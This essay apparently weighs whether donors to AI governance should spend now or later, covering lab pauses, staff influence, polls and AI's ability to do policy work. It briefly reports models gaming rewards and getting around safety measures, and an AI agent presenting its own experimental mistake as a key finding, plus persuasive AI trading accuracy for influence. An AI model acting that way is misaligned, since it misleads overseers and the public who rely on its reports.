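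On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

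*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though they might react differently to a six-month one. Anthropic also decides for itself when to resume. A donor can't tell from one voluntary pause whether the company would pause again if it were losing to competitors.

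### How long staff can bargain

Employees can press for safety from inside AI companies because the companies need them. They may lose that bargaining power once AI automates their work, because companies will need researchers much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, growth 500 times as fast would multiply AI's effort by 21 in a year. If people did half the research one year, they would do less than 5% of it the next. Amodei's method of spreading good practices through recruits would stop working at about the same time, since companies would no longer be competing for researchers.

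Staff at AI companies may soon lose bargaining power as AI becomes able to replace researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, and a day earlier it had said that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold. Doubling the pace is far from replacing the researchers, so this evidence suggests that staff have lost little bargaining power so far.

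If the argument is right, staff should have had considerable influence in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. An earlier count of 1,134 signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Within about four months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and Amodei had proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

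This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff caused the changes. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so the letter wasn't simply a demand from employees to their bosses. And OpenAI attributed its August measures to the break-in and Astra's abilities.

Events in the autumn showed the limits of what employees can do. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. One of them believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, though this is only one side's account. Whatever the reason, OpenAI evidently thought it could manage without them, so a few researchers acting alone may already have little power. David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that the company was not taking enough care.

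The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has urged employees who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. A company loses skilled people when they leave, but each employee can leave only once, and the colleagues who remain may care less about safety.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic announced its delay six days later, but the article can't have caused the delay, because a spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills.

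Some people at the companies want to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Employees would then be among the few people who could tell outsiders what those models were doing. They could therefore still have influence as witnesses after losing it as workers, as long as companies still let them see the important evidence and the law protects those who speak up.

### The antitrust suit

A shared slowdown also carries legal risk. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

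US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But the subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar speeches by several executives are poor evidence of one.

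Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from talking to one another, which makes it harder to coordinate promises that depend on rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

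A law that slowed every company would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The suit therefore makes legislation more valuable compared with private agreements. A company can still act alone and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did in November. Employees who organise across companies also need legal advice, since the antitrust protection for unions may not cover a loose coalition that wants to change how its members' employers build AI.

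### Documents that set how models behave

Companies are also writing down how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a short list of principles for its model Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning. These documents cover questions such as when a model should refuse a request, how honest it should be, and whose instructions take priority.

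Outsiders have had some influence here too. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The same year OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set such rules. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was working with religious scholars. Hashim and Irwin quoted OpenAI's Altman objecting to treating AI models as having religious force or surrendering human judgment to them. The companies evidently still disagree about basic questions.

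Early influence could last because companies use existing models to help train and test new ones, so a model's behaviour can carry over to its successors. Both companies also let anyone reuse their documents, so rivals can easily copy a well-written passage. A company may also find it awkward to change behaviour that people have come to rely on.

On the other hand, a company can rewrite its document at any time and train the next model to follow the new version. Anthropic's first list lasted less than three years. The text also may not determine how the model behaves. Mills describes how models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety measures. Someone could therefore win an argument about a sentence in the constitution without changing the model's behavior.

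Early influence on a company's safety norms probably lasts longest on questions where the norm costs the company little, such as whether a model should refuse to help someone seize power illegally. It probably fades soonest on how agreeable a chatbot should be, because the company can earn more by changing its policy.

### What outside money can buy

Outside donors can pay for independent evaluators, support for employees, better tests, and scrutiny of how models behave. Charities can do most of this work, so money in donor-advised funds can pay for it. Donors can't buy a vote in a company's decisions or force it to keep a promise.

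Independent evaluators need money that doesn't come from the companies they inspect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Companies and evaluators are still working out such terms, which matter because Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence. An evaluator with secure funding can turn down an assessment if the company's terms are bad.

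Employees may need lawyers, a confidential place to take their concerns, and an income if they leave. A fund that paid 20 departing researchers $300,000 each for a year would cost $6 million. Donors could also pay organisers to recruit employees who would act together if a company crossed a line they had agreed on beforehand. Recruiting them would take time, because people have to trust one another before they risk their jobs.

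One of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning its pause was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Better tests would address this. Another group could test whether models follow their published documents in long conversations or when working with other AI systems. AI can probably do much of this testing, but a company is more likely to listen to people it already knows.

Suppose staff influence falls by 90% once AI fully automates research, and the chance that this happens within three years is 60% (range 40% to 80%). The expected share of influence left after three years is then 46% (28% to 64%). A coalition that starts late also has less time to build trust, so suppose it keeps only 70% to 90% of its value. A donor who waits would then keep about 37% of their leverage (20% to 58%).

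For the wording of a framework, by contrast, waiting can be better because promises erode. If a donor cares only about a company's conduct three years from now, and a promise loses half its value in that time, a promise made in 2029 is worth twice as much as one made today. But an early promise can also influence rivals and laws. If half its value comes from that influence, today's promise is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the later one is worth 0.5, so d in the break-even rule is about 0.67.

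The table applies these estimates to a three-year wait, with middle values in brackets. For frameworks, the input is a 70% to 90% chance that companies are still open to outside proposals. For the other two, it is the share of choices still open, which is 40% to 70% for evaluators and 50% to 90% for model behaviour. These inputs are judgments, as is the assumption that the price of influence rises by up to half in all three cases.

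| What the donor funds | Surviving leverage |
|---|---|
| Support and organising for staff | 20%–58% (37%) |
| Terms and funding for independent evaluators | 27%–70% (44%) |
| Norms for model behaviour | 33%–90% (56%) |
| Framework wording, as an example for rivals and laws | 31%–60% (43%) |
| Framework wording, for conduct in three years only | 93%–180% (128%) |

If savings double in three years, then for work that people do almost entirely themselves, spending now is better when less than 45% of today's leverage will remain by then. At the middle values, support for staff clearly meets this condition, while evaluators and frameworks meant as a model for law meet it only narrowly. Work on model behaviour and attempts to win a promise that matters only in 2029 can wait a little. If AI could do half the work, the threshold would fall to 25%, and saving would be better for everything in the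 table at the middle values. AI is unlikely to be able to do half the work of organising staff, because employees have to trust the people who ask them to take the risk.

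## Public opinion

Legislators, candidates and AI companies take some notice of public opinion, so a donor may want to shape opinion on AI before people make up their minds. Doing so early makes sense only if people are easier to persuade now than later and the effect lasts until a decision depends on it.

People discussing AI polls often mix up what respondents answer, how much they care, and whether their party has given them a position to follow. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without letting the issue affect their vote, or care deeply about AI without knowing where their party stands.

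### What people answer

The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeat the same question, because changes in wording can't then explain changes in the answers. The Pew Research Center has the longest such series on AI. Gallup has run another with Bentley University, and Fox News has repeatedly asked how worried people are about AI. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) reports two similar polls by YouGov.

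| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? | Roughly 5,000 to 11,000 adults | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 |
| Gallup: does AI do more harm than good? | Roughly 3,000 to 6,000 adults | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2024, 31% in 2025 |
| YouGov: should there be more regulation of the AI industry? | US adults | 57% in 2023, 72% in September 2024 |
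| Fox News: how worried are you about AI? | Voters | 56% extremely or very worried in late 2023, 63% in December 2025 |

Public concern about AI doesn't simply follow what AI can do. Pew's surveys show one big jump in concern, in the months after ChatGPT came out. Concern then stayed level for two years while the models became far more capable. Gallup's measure fell, but support for regulation and strong worry both rose.

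All four series end before the security incidents of 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, which asked about the pace of AI with different wording.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
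| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow research and development? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety? | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
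| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question gave respondents a reason to slow down and a point at which to resume. The gap is three times as large as the change in Fox's series over two years, so a donor should be wary of any trend drawn from polls with different wording.

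The same caution applies to a poll that Transformer published in December 2026 under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". It appeared in the same series on the next presidential election as Trahan's essay. Many voters do want this, but how many depends on what they think would be lost by slowing down. A Politico poll that September found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. The questions differ, but fear of AI was clearly common well before most governance groups had much money.

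Polls from advocacy groups need to be read more carefully. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would argue against an off switch, so the result is a poor guide to which bill voters would support.

### How much they care

Only 3% of American voters picked AI as the country's most important problem in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to Hashim and colleagues. An NBC poll that month found the same share for data centres. After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

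The exit polls seem to contradict this. Gage reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day, 42% of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or their most important issue (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Both sets of results can be right, because many people care somewhat about the issue but hardly anyone ranks it first. A voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

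It is also unclear how many of the 56% were voting about AI itself. Gage describes the subject as AI and data centres, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both describe it as AI data centres. Reason adds that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity. If so, many of the 56% may have been voting about electricity prices rather than AI.

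The data centre ballot measures are firmer evidence because people voted on them. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and went against data centres in 40. They passed 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals to help construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

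Some of the measures responded to particular projects, so the places that voted were not typical. But opposition is also broad. In a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and hearing that data centres power Netflix and satellite navigation did little to persuade them. They said those services already worked and asked why more data centres were needed.

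Opposition to data centres is a real political force, but safety advocates can't assume that someone who votes against a data centre also wants a federal agency to test AI models. The issue also didn't clearly win elections. According to Reason magazine, Democrats who led with data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too.

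### Whether the parties have taken sides

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind, not with a settled opinion. They pick up messages from politicians and the media, and tend to reject the ones they recognise as coming from the other side. The people who follow politics most closely move towards the shared view when leaders of both parties agree, and move apart when those leaders disagree. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War, which well-informed liberals supported in 1964, when most leaders did, and opposed by 1970, when liberal leaders had turned against it.

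If Zaller is right, opinion is easiest to shape before the parties have given clear cues. That period seems to be ending for AI. In mid-2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to build it first, according to Time. In January 2025, 73% of Americans supported requiring government approval of advanced models before release, with identical support in both parties, according to Public Citizen. By September and October 2026, the parties differed by 22 to 27 points on the pace of AI.

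The gap is much smaller on other questions. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted to put protecting the public first. However, six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries on regulation, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. This is roughly what Zaller's theory predicts, because President Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown, while hardly any politician opposes safety as such.

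Most of the change also seems to have come from Democrats. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 points higher in AP-NORC's September poll than in Fox's January poll, while the Republican share was 54% in both. The two polls worded the question differently, so this is only suggestive, but when Fox repeated its own question about worry, worry had risen 10 points among Democrats and 7 among voters as a whole. Republicans have not clearly become less worried.

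Party cues can arrive quickly. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had largely refused to engage with the subject. By mid-September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. That month, Vice President JD Vance, a possible Republican candidate in 2028, gave his party a more mixed cue. Stokel-Walker reports that Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse", a phrase that appeals to distrust of both regulation and big technology companies.

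Many Republicans have yet to settle on a view. *Trump and AI* reports that 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, although 77% approved of his performance overall. In three surveys that the Institute for Family Studies (2026) ran in 2025, voters of both parties opposed preemption while Republican leaders were trying to pass it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

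### Whether advocacy could make AI partisan

Climate change is the usual warning that an issue can become partisan. In 1998, just under half of Democrats and of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Conservative think tanks had been fighting climate policy since the 1990s, so having Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, as a messenger was at most part of the cause, though people often blame him for the split.

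Attaching a politician's name to an AI issue already changes how people answer polls about it. A Politico poll from February 2026 found that views on data centres swing when people associate a project with Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). The Rainey Center asked about a pledge, described as Trump's, that would make technology companies build their own power plants so that residents' bills didn't rise. Support was 65% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats, although protecting people from higher bills is not a particularly Republican idea.

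Some advocates, such as the populist network Tomorrow Together, are deliberately making the issue partisan. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. That may have been sensible campaigning in a year when voters disliked both Trump and data centres. But it may also lead Republican senators to see AI safety as something Democrats want, and a federal law still needs Republican votes.

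Members of Congress have not yet fully divided along party lines on AI. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found the party averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. A safety group that campaigns mainly against data centres would join the one AI dispute that already follows party lines in Congress, even though the two parties' voters largely agree about data centres.

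### How long persuasion lasts

The effects of even a successful campaign to change minds may not last until 2029. In 2006, political scientists persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of early advertising. The heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points in the week it ran, but nearly all of that effect was gone a week later.

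The effects of written arguments last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave people newspaper opinion pieces to read and then surveyed them repeatedly. About half of the initial effect on readers' opinions had disappeared after ten days, but most of the rest remained after a month. Opinions changed by similar amounts whichever party the readers supported.

Long conversations have the best record of changing opinions. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami made voters less prejudiced against transgender people for at least three months. In later experiments with nearly 7,000 voters, similar conversations about immigration and transgender rights had small effects, about 0.08 standard deviations, that lasted at least four months. Conversations in which canvassers only argued their case, without exchanging personal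 stories, had no detectable effect.

These studies suggest that a donor who wants voters to be worried about AI in 2029 shouldn't buy advertising in 2027, though none of the studies was about AI or followed people for close to three years. People's minds are easy to change on a new issue because they have thought little about it, and the next message can easily change them back for the same reason.

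Public attention fades too. In a 1972 article on ecology, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle. Experts know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it, people gradually realise what a solution would require, and interest declines. After that, the issue gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals. Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and aren't exciting enough to stay in the news for long.

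AI fits only part of this description. Many people benefit from it, and so far it has seriously harmed few of them. But new models keep producing new events, and if AI takes jobs on a large scale, it will hurt far more than a minority. Public attention may therefore keep returning. Downs also thought that agencies and programmes set up during a period of alarm usually outlast it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, set up in 1970 amid alarm over pollution, still operates. This gives donors a reason to help create institutions while public attention is high, rather than spend money trying to prolong that attention.

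### Events may persuade people for free

Someone who favors saving could object that donors would be paying for a shift in opinion that events will bring about anyway. The 14-point jump that Pew measured in 2023 represents about 36 million American adults, and a campaign that achieved the same at $10 per person would have cost $360 million. The jump came mostly from a product launch and the news that followed, though open letters from scientists and safety groups, which cost very little, probably helped. If AI systems keep breaking into other people's computers and start replacing more workers, the public will hear about it without donors' help, and each advertisement or speech may then reach a more interested audience.

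The polls support only part of this objection. Concern stayed flat in Pew's surveys from 2023 to 2025, so progress in AI doesn't reliably make people more worried. Events that do worry people also don't determine which policies they will support. In 2026, much of the public's unease became opposition to data centres, which can at most slow AI down and may only move construction to another county.

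Advocates of spending now reply that attention is useless without prepared proposals and people the public trusts. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a conference in September that brought together the left-wing senator and Trump's former strategist to discuss the dangers of AI. Janssen saw a real desire to act but no clear way to do so. In Mills's account, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted that there was not yet a robust set of policy answers to workers' fears. Bipartisan Senate talks that September stalled within three weeks, which also suggests that attention alone isn't enough.

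I find no good counter to this reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify every kind of early spending.

It supports drafting bills and training spokespeople, but not buying advertisements that people will forget before a bill comes up.

### Estimates for a three-year wait

For advertising meant to affect a decision in 2029, the leverage of a dollar is flat or rising between now and then. Suppose a quarter of the initial effect of advertising in 2026 would survive until the decision, which is generous given the Texas result, and the price of influence doubles in the meantime. A dollar spent in 2029 would then do 1 ÷ (0.25 × 2) = 2 times as much as one spent today, before any investment growth. If events had already persuaded half of the people the campaign could reach, it would do the same amount as one spent today.

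Work to stop the parties from taking opposite sides on AI is different, because presidential candidates will give their supporters strong cues in 2027 and 2028. Suppose there is a 20% to 50% chance that the parties still haven't taken fixed positions by the end of 2029. Suppose also that the work keeps a fifth of its value once they have taken fixed positions, and that its price rises by up to half.

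The value of spokespeople and prepared proposals depends on how many surges of public attention they are ready for. Suppose they take a year to prepare, surges are equally likely in every year, and the outcome can still be influenced for five years. A donor who starts now will have them ready for four of those years, while one who starts in three years will have them ready for only one, and so have 25% as much leverage. That share rises to 50% if the outcome can be influenced for seven years, and to 67% if it can be influenced for ten.

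The table gives the results, with middle values in brackets. The inputs are judgments.

| What the donor funds | Surviving leverage | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising to raise concern by 2029 | 100%–200% (150%) | Flat or rising |
| Keeping support in both parties | 24%–60% (38%) | Falling |
| Spokespeople and prepared proposals | 25%–67% (50%) | Falling |

For work that people do almost entirely themselves, spending now is again better than saving if less than 45% of today's leverage will remain later. Keeping support in both parties meets this condition at the middle value. Spokespeople and proposals meet it if the donor expects the outcome to be settled within about six years. Advertising is far from meeting it, so a donor can save the advertising budget. The donor can start now on finding people whom Republican voters trust, before those voters take a firmer cue from the 2028 primaries.

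## Whether AI labour can replace human governance and advocacy work

The case for saving depends on AI soon doing much of the work that governance groups now pay people to do. Governance work ranges from reading bills, which AI already does well, to voting on them, which only legislators can do. Most of a group's budget goes on tasks in between, such as researching policy, drafting laws, writing to officials, persuading voters, briefing staff and building coalitions.

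Researchers have tested AI on research, legal writing, letters and persuasion, but hardly at all on more political tasks such as lobbying and negotiation, so estimates for those tasks have to rest on indirect evidence. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a broad benchmark of 206 work tasks that covers legal work but omits government, because they chose the fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

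### Policy research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has run the closest thing to a test of policy research by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including writing short research reports, researching data centres, and designing experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

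*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A policy group that published such a mistake could lose officials' trust.

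In November, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand, including newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a donor who runs a hundred AI analysts can't rely on another copy to choose the best report.

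If the two rounds are comparable, the best model's shortfall shrank from 35% to 18% within a month. That pace makes the saver's forecast of capable AI researchers by 2029 look reasonable, at least for desk work.

These scores don't measure the share of labour AI replaces, because someone still has to find and fix the errors. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours. If checking and repairing an AI draft takes four hours, AI has replaced 60% of the labour. If it takes nine hours because the central argument is wrong, AI has replaced 10%, even if the draft met most of the requirements. The share can also jump. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that work.

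Savers hope for AI that can take a project from question to finished answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this in machine learning by asking models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Policy research is a different subject, but it also requires noticing when an idea isn't working and trying another.

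Most direct tests on policy documents are older. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that 13 models struggled to turn scientific papers into good policy briefs, but models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones. *PolicyLLM* (2026) argues that general-purpose models often have trouble with policy tasks.

A newer test shows why policy analysis is hard to grade. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares the scores that different models gave to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large technology companies. On antitrust, four general-purpose models gave it between 79 and 100, while a model calibrated to the researchers' scoring guide gave it 50. On national security, the general-purpose models gave it between 0 and 11, and the calibrated model gave it 43. The general-purpose models may well be right, since the law is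 mainly about competition, but they disagreed with one another on civil and human rights, where their scores ranged from 29 to 54. A donor who buys AI analysis will still need someone to decide what a good law should achieve.

### Drafting and monitoring

AI drafts contracts better than it drafts laws. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), specially trained models can produce impressive documents in private law, but commercially available models are limited at drafting legislation. A contract usually binds a few parties who have agreed to it, whereas a statute has to fit with thousands of existing provisions and withstand lawyers paid to find loopholes. Drafters may not discover a mistake in a statute until a court rules on it years later.

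Polished writing can hide such mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, which requires drafting a judgment, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the examiners praised the style. The models included Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old. Current models probably cite the law much more accurately, but a lawyer still has to check a bill closely because its references can be wrong even when it sounds confident.

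Outside groups also rarely write the final text of a bill. In the US Congress, government lawyers redraft most bills, and sponsors change them in negotiations. A group's draft gives a legislator a place to start, and AI can already produce one in minutes. It can also adapt the draft to the existing laws of each of the 50 states, which few advocacy groups could afford to pay lawyers to do.

Monitoring is even easier to automate. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025, and a program can read every one, compare each amendment with the previous text and alert staff to changes. Its main limitation is that it misses information nobody has written down. For example, a lobbyist may know that a sponsor has privately given up on a bill, or that a committee chair will accept one clause in exchange for another.

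### Letters and comments to officials

In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe testing whether AI could write convincingly to politicians. In 2020, before chatbots became common, they had students write letters for and against policies on six subjects, including gun control, taxes and policing. They used the letters as examples for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

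The response rates differed by only 2% overall. They did not differ meaningfully on gun control, health and education, but legislators answered the AI letters about 4% less often on the other three subjects. Some of the AI letters contained careless mistakes, such as one that began with a woman's name and then described the writer as a single father. Legislators from small districts said they could spot others because they knew most of their constituents.

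A reply shows that a letter seemed genuine enough to answer, but not that it changed anyone's mind, and an office may send the same reply to everyone. The experiment also took place before legislators had much reason to suspect that AI had written a letter, whereas they now know that anyone can produce a thousand different letters in an afternoon.

A letter to a legislator works partly as a signal that a voter cared enough to write it. Suppose an office receives 50 letters about a bill, and staff assume each took half an hour to write. If someone adds 450 AI-written letters that staff can't tell from the rest, only one letter in ten is genuine, and the 50 real writers lose influence. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to discount the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings, where faking support is harder.

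Officials have already seen crude forms of mass-generated advocacy. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers. One campaign had generated more than 8 million of them, and a single student about 7 million. These were easy to detect because only 6% of all the comments were unique, but AI could make every comment different.

The nearest evidence suggests that officials would not discount a good argument because they knew AI had written it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that arguments about policy proposals were no less persuasive when people were told that an expert AI model had written them than when they were told that a human policy expert had. But these were members of the public judging an argument, while a legislator also wants to know who sent it and whether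 they vote in the district.

AI labour should therefore be more useful for comments that officials judge by their content. US agencies must respond to significant points in public comments on proposed rules, but they don't have to count comments as votes. One comment that identifies an error in a cost estimate can matter more than a million that express support. AI can find the error, but an AI system has no standing to sue if the agency ignores it. A group that wants to sue normally has to show that the rule harms the group or one of its members.

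### Persuading the public

AI can already persuade strangers in writing better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to change their view, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

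AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without that limit, its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

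False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A governance group that needs legislators to believe its evidence would take a serious risk by using those methods on voters.

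The earlier experiments also found that models persuaded best by supplying information. Telling a model to imitate deep canvassing, the long, personal doorstep conversations that have durably changed some voters' minds, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. So AI seems to persuade differently from the best human canvassers, and a campaign might still want both.

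Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is another reason to save an advertising budget for a decision in 2029, because conversations in 2027 would have little effect by then and later ones will probably be cheaper.

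AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with an unrelated chat, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. In separate experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour. A group that wants voters to call their senator should therefore measure calls, because a change in opinion may not produce any.

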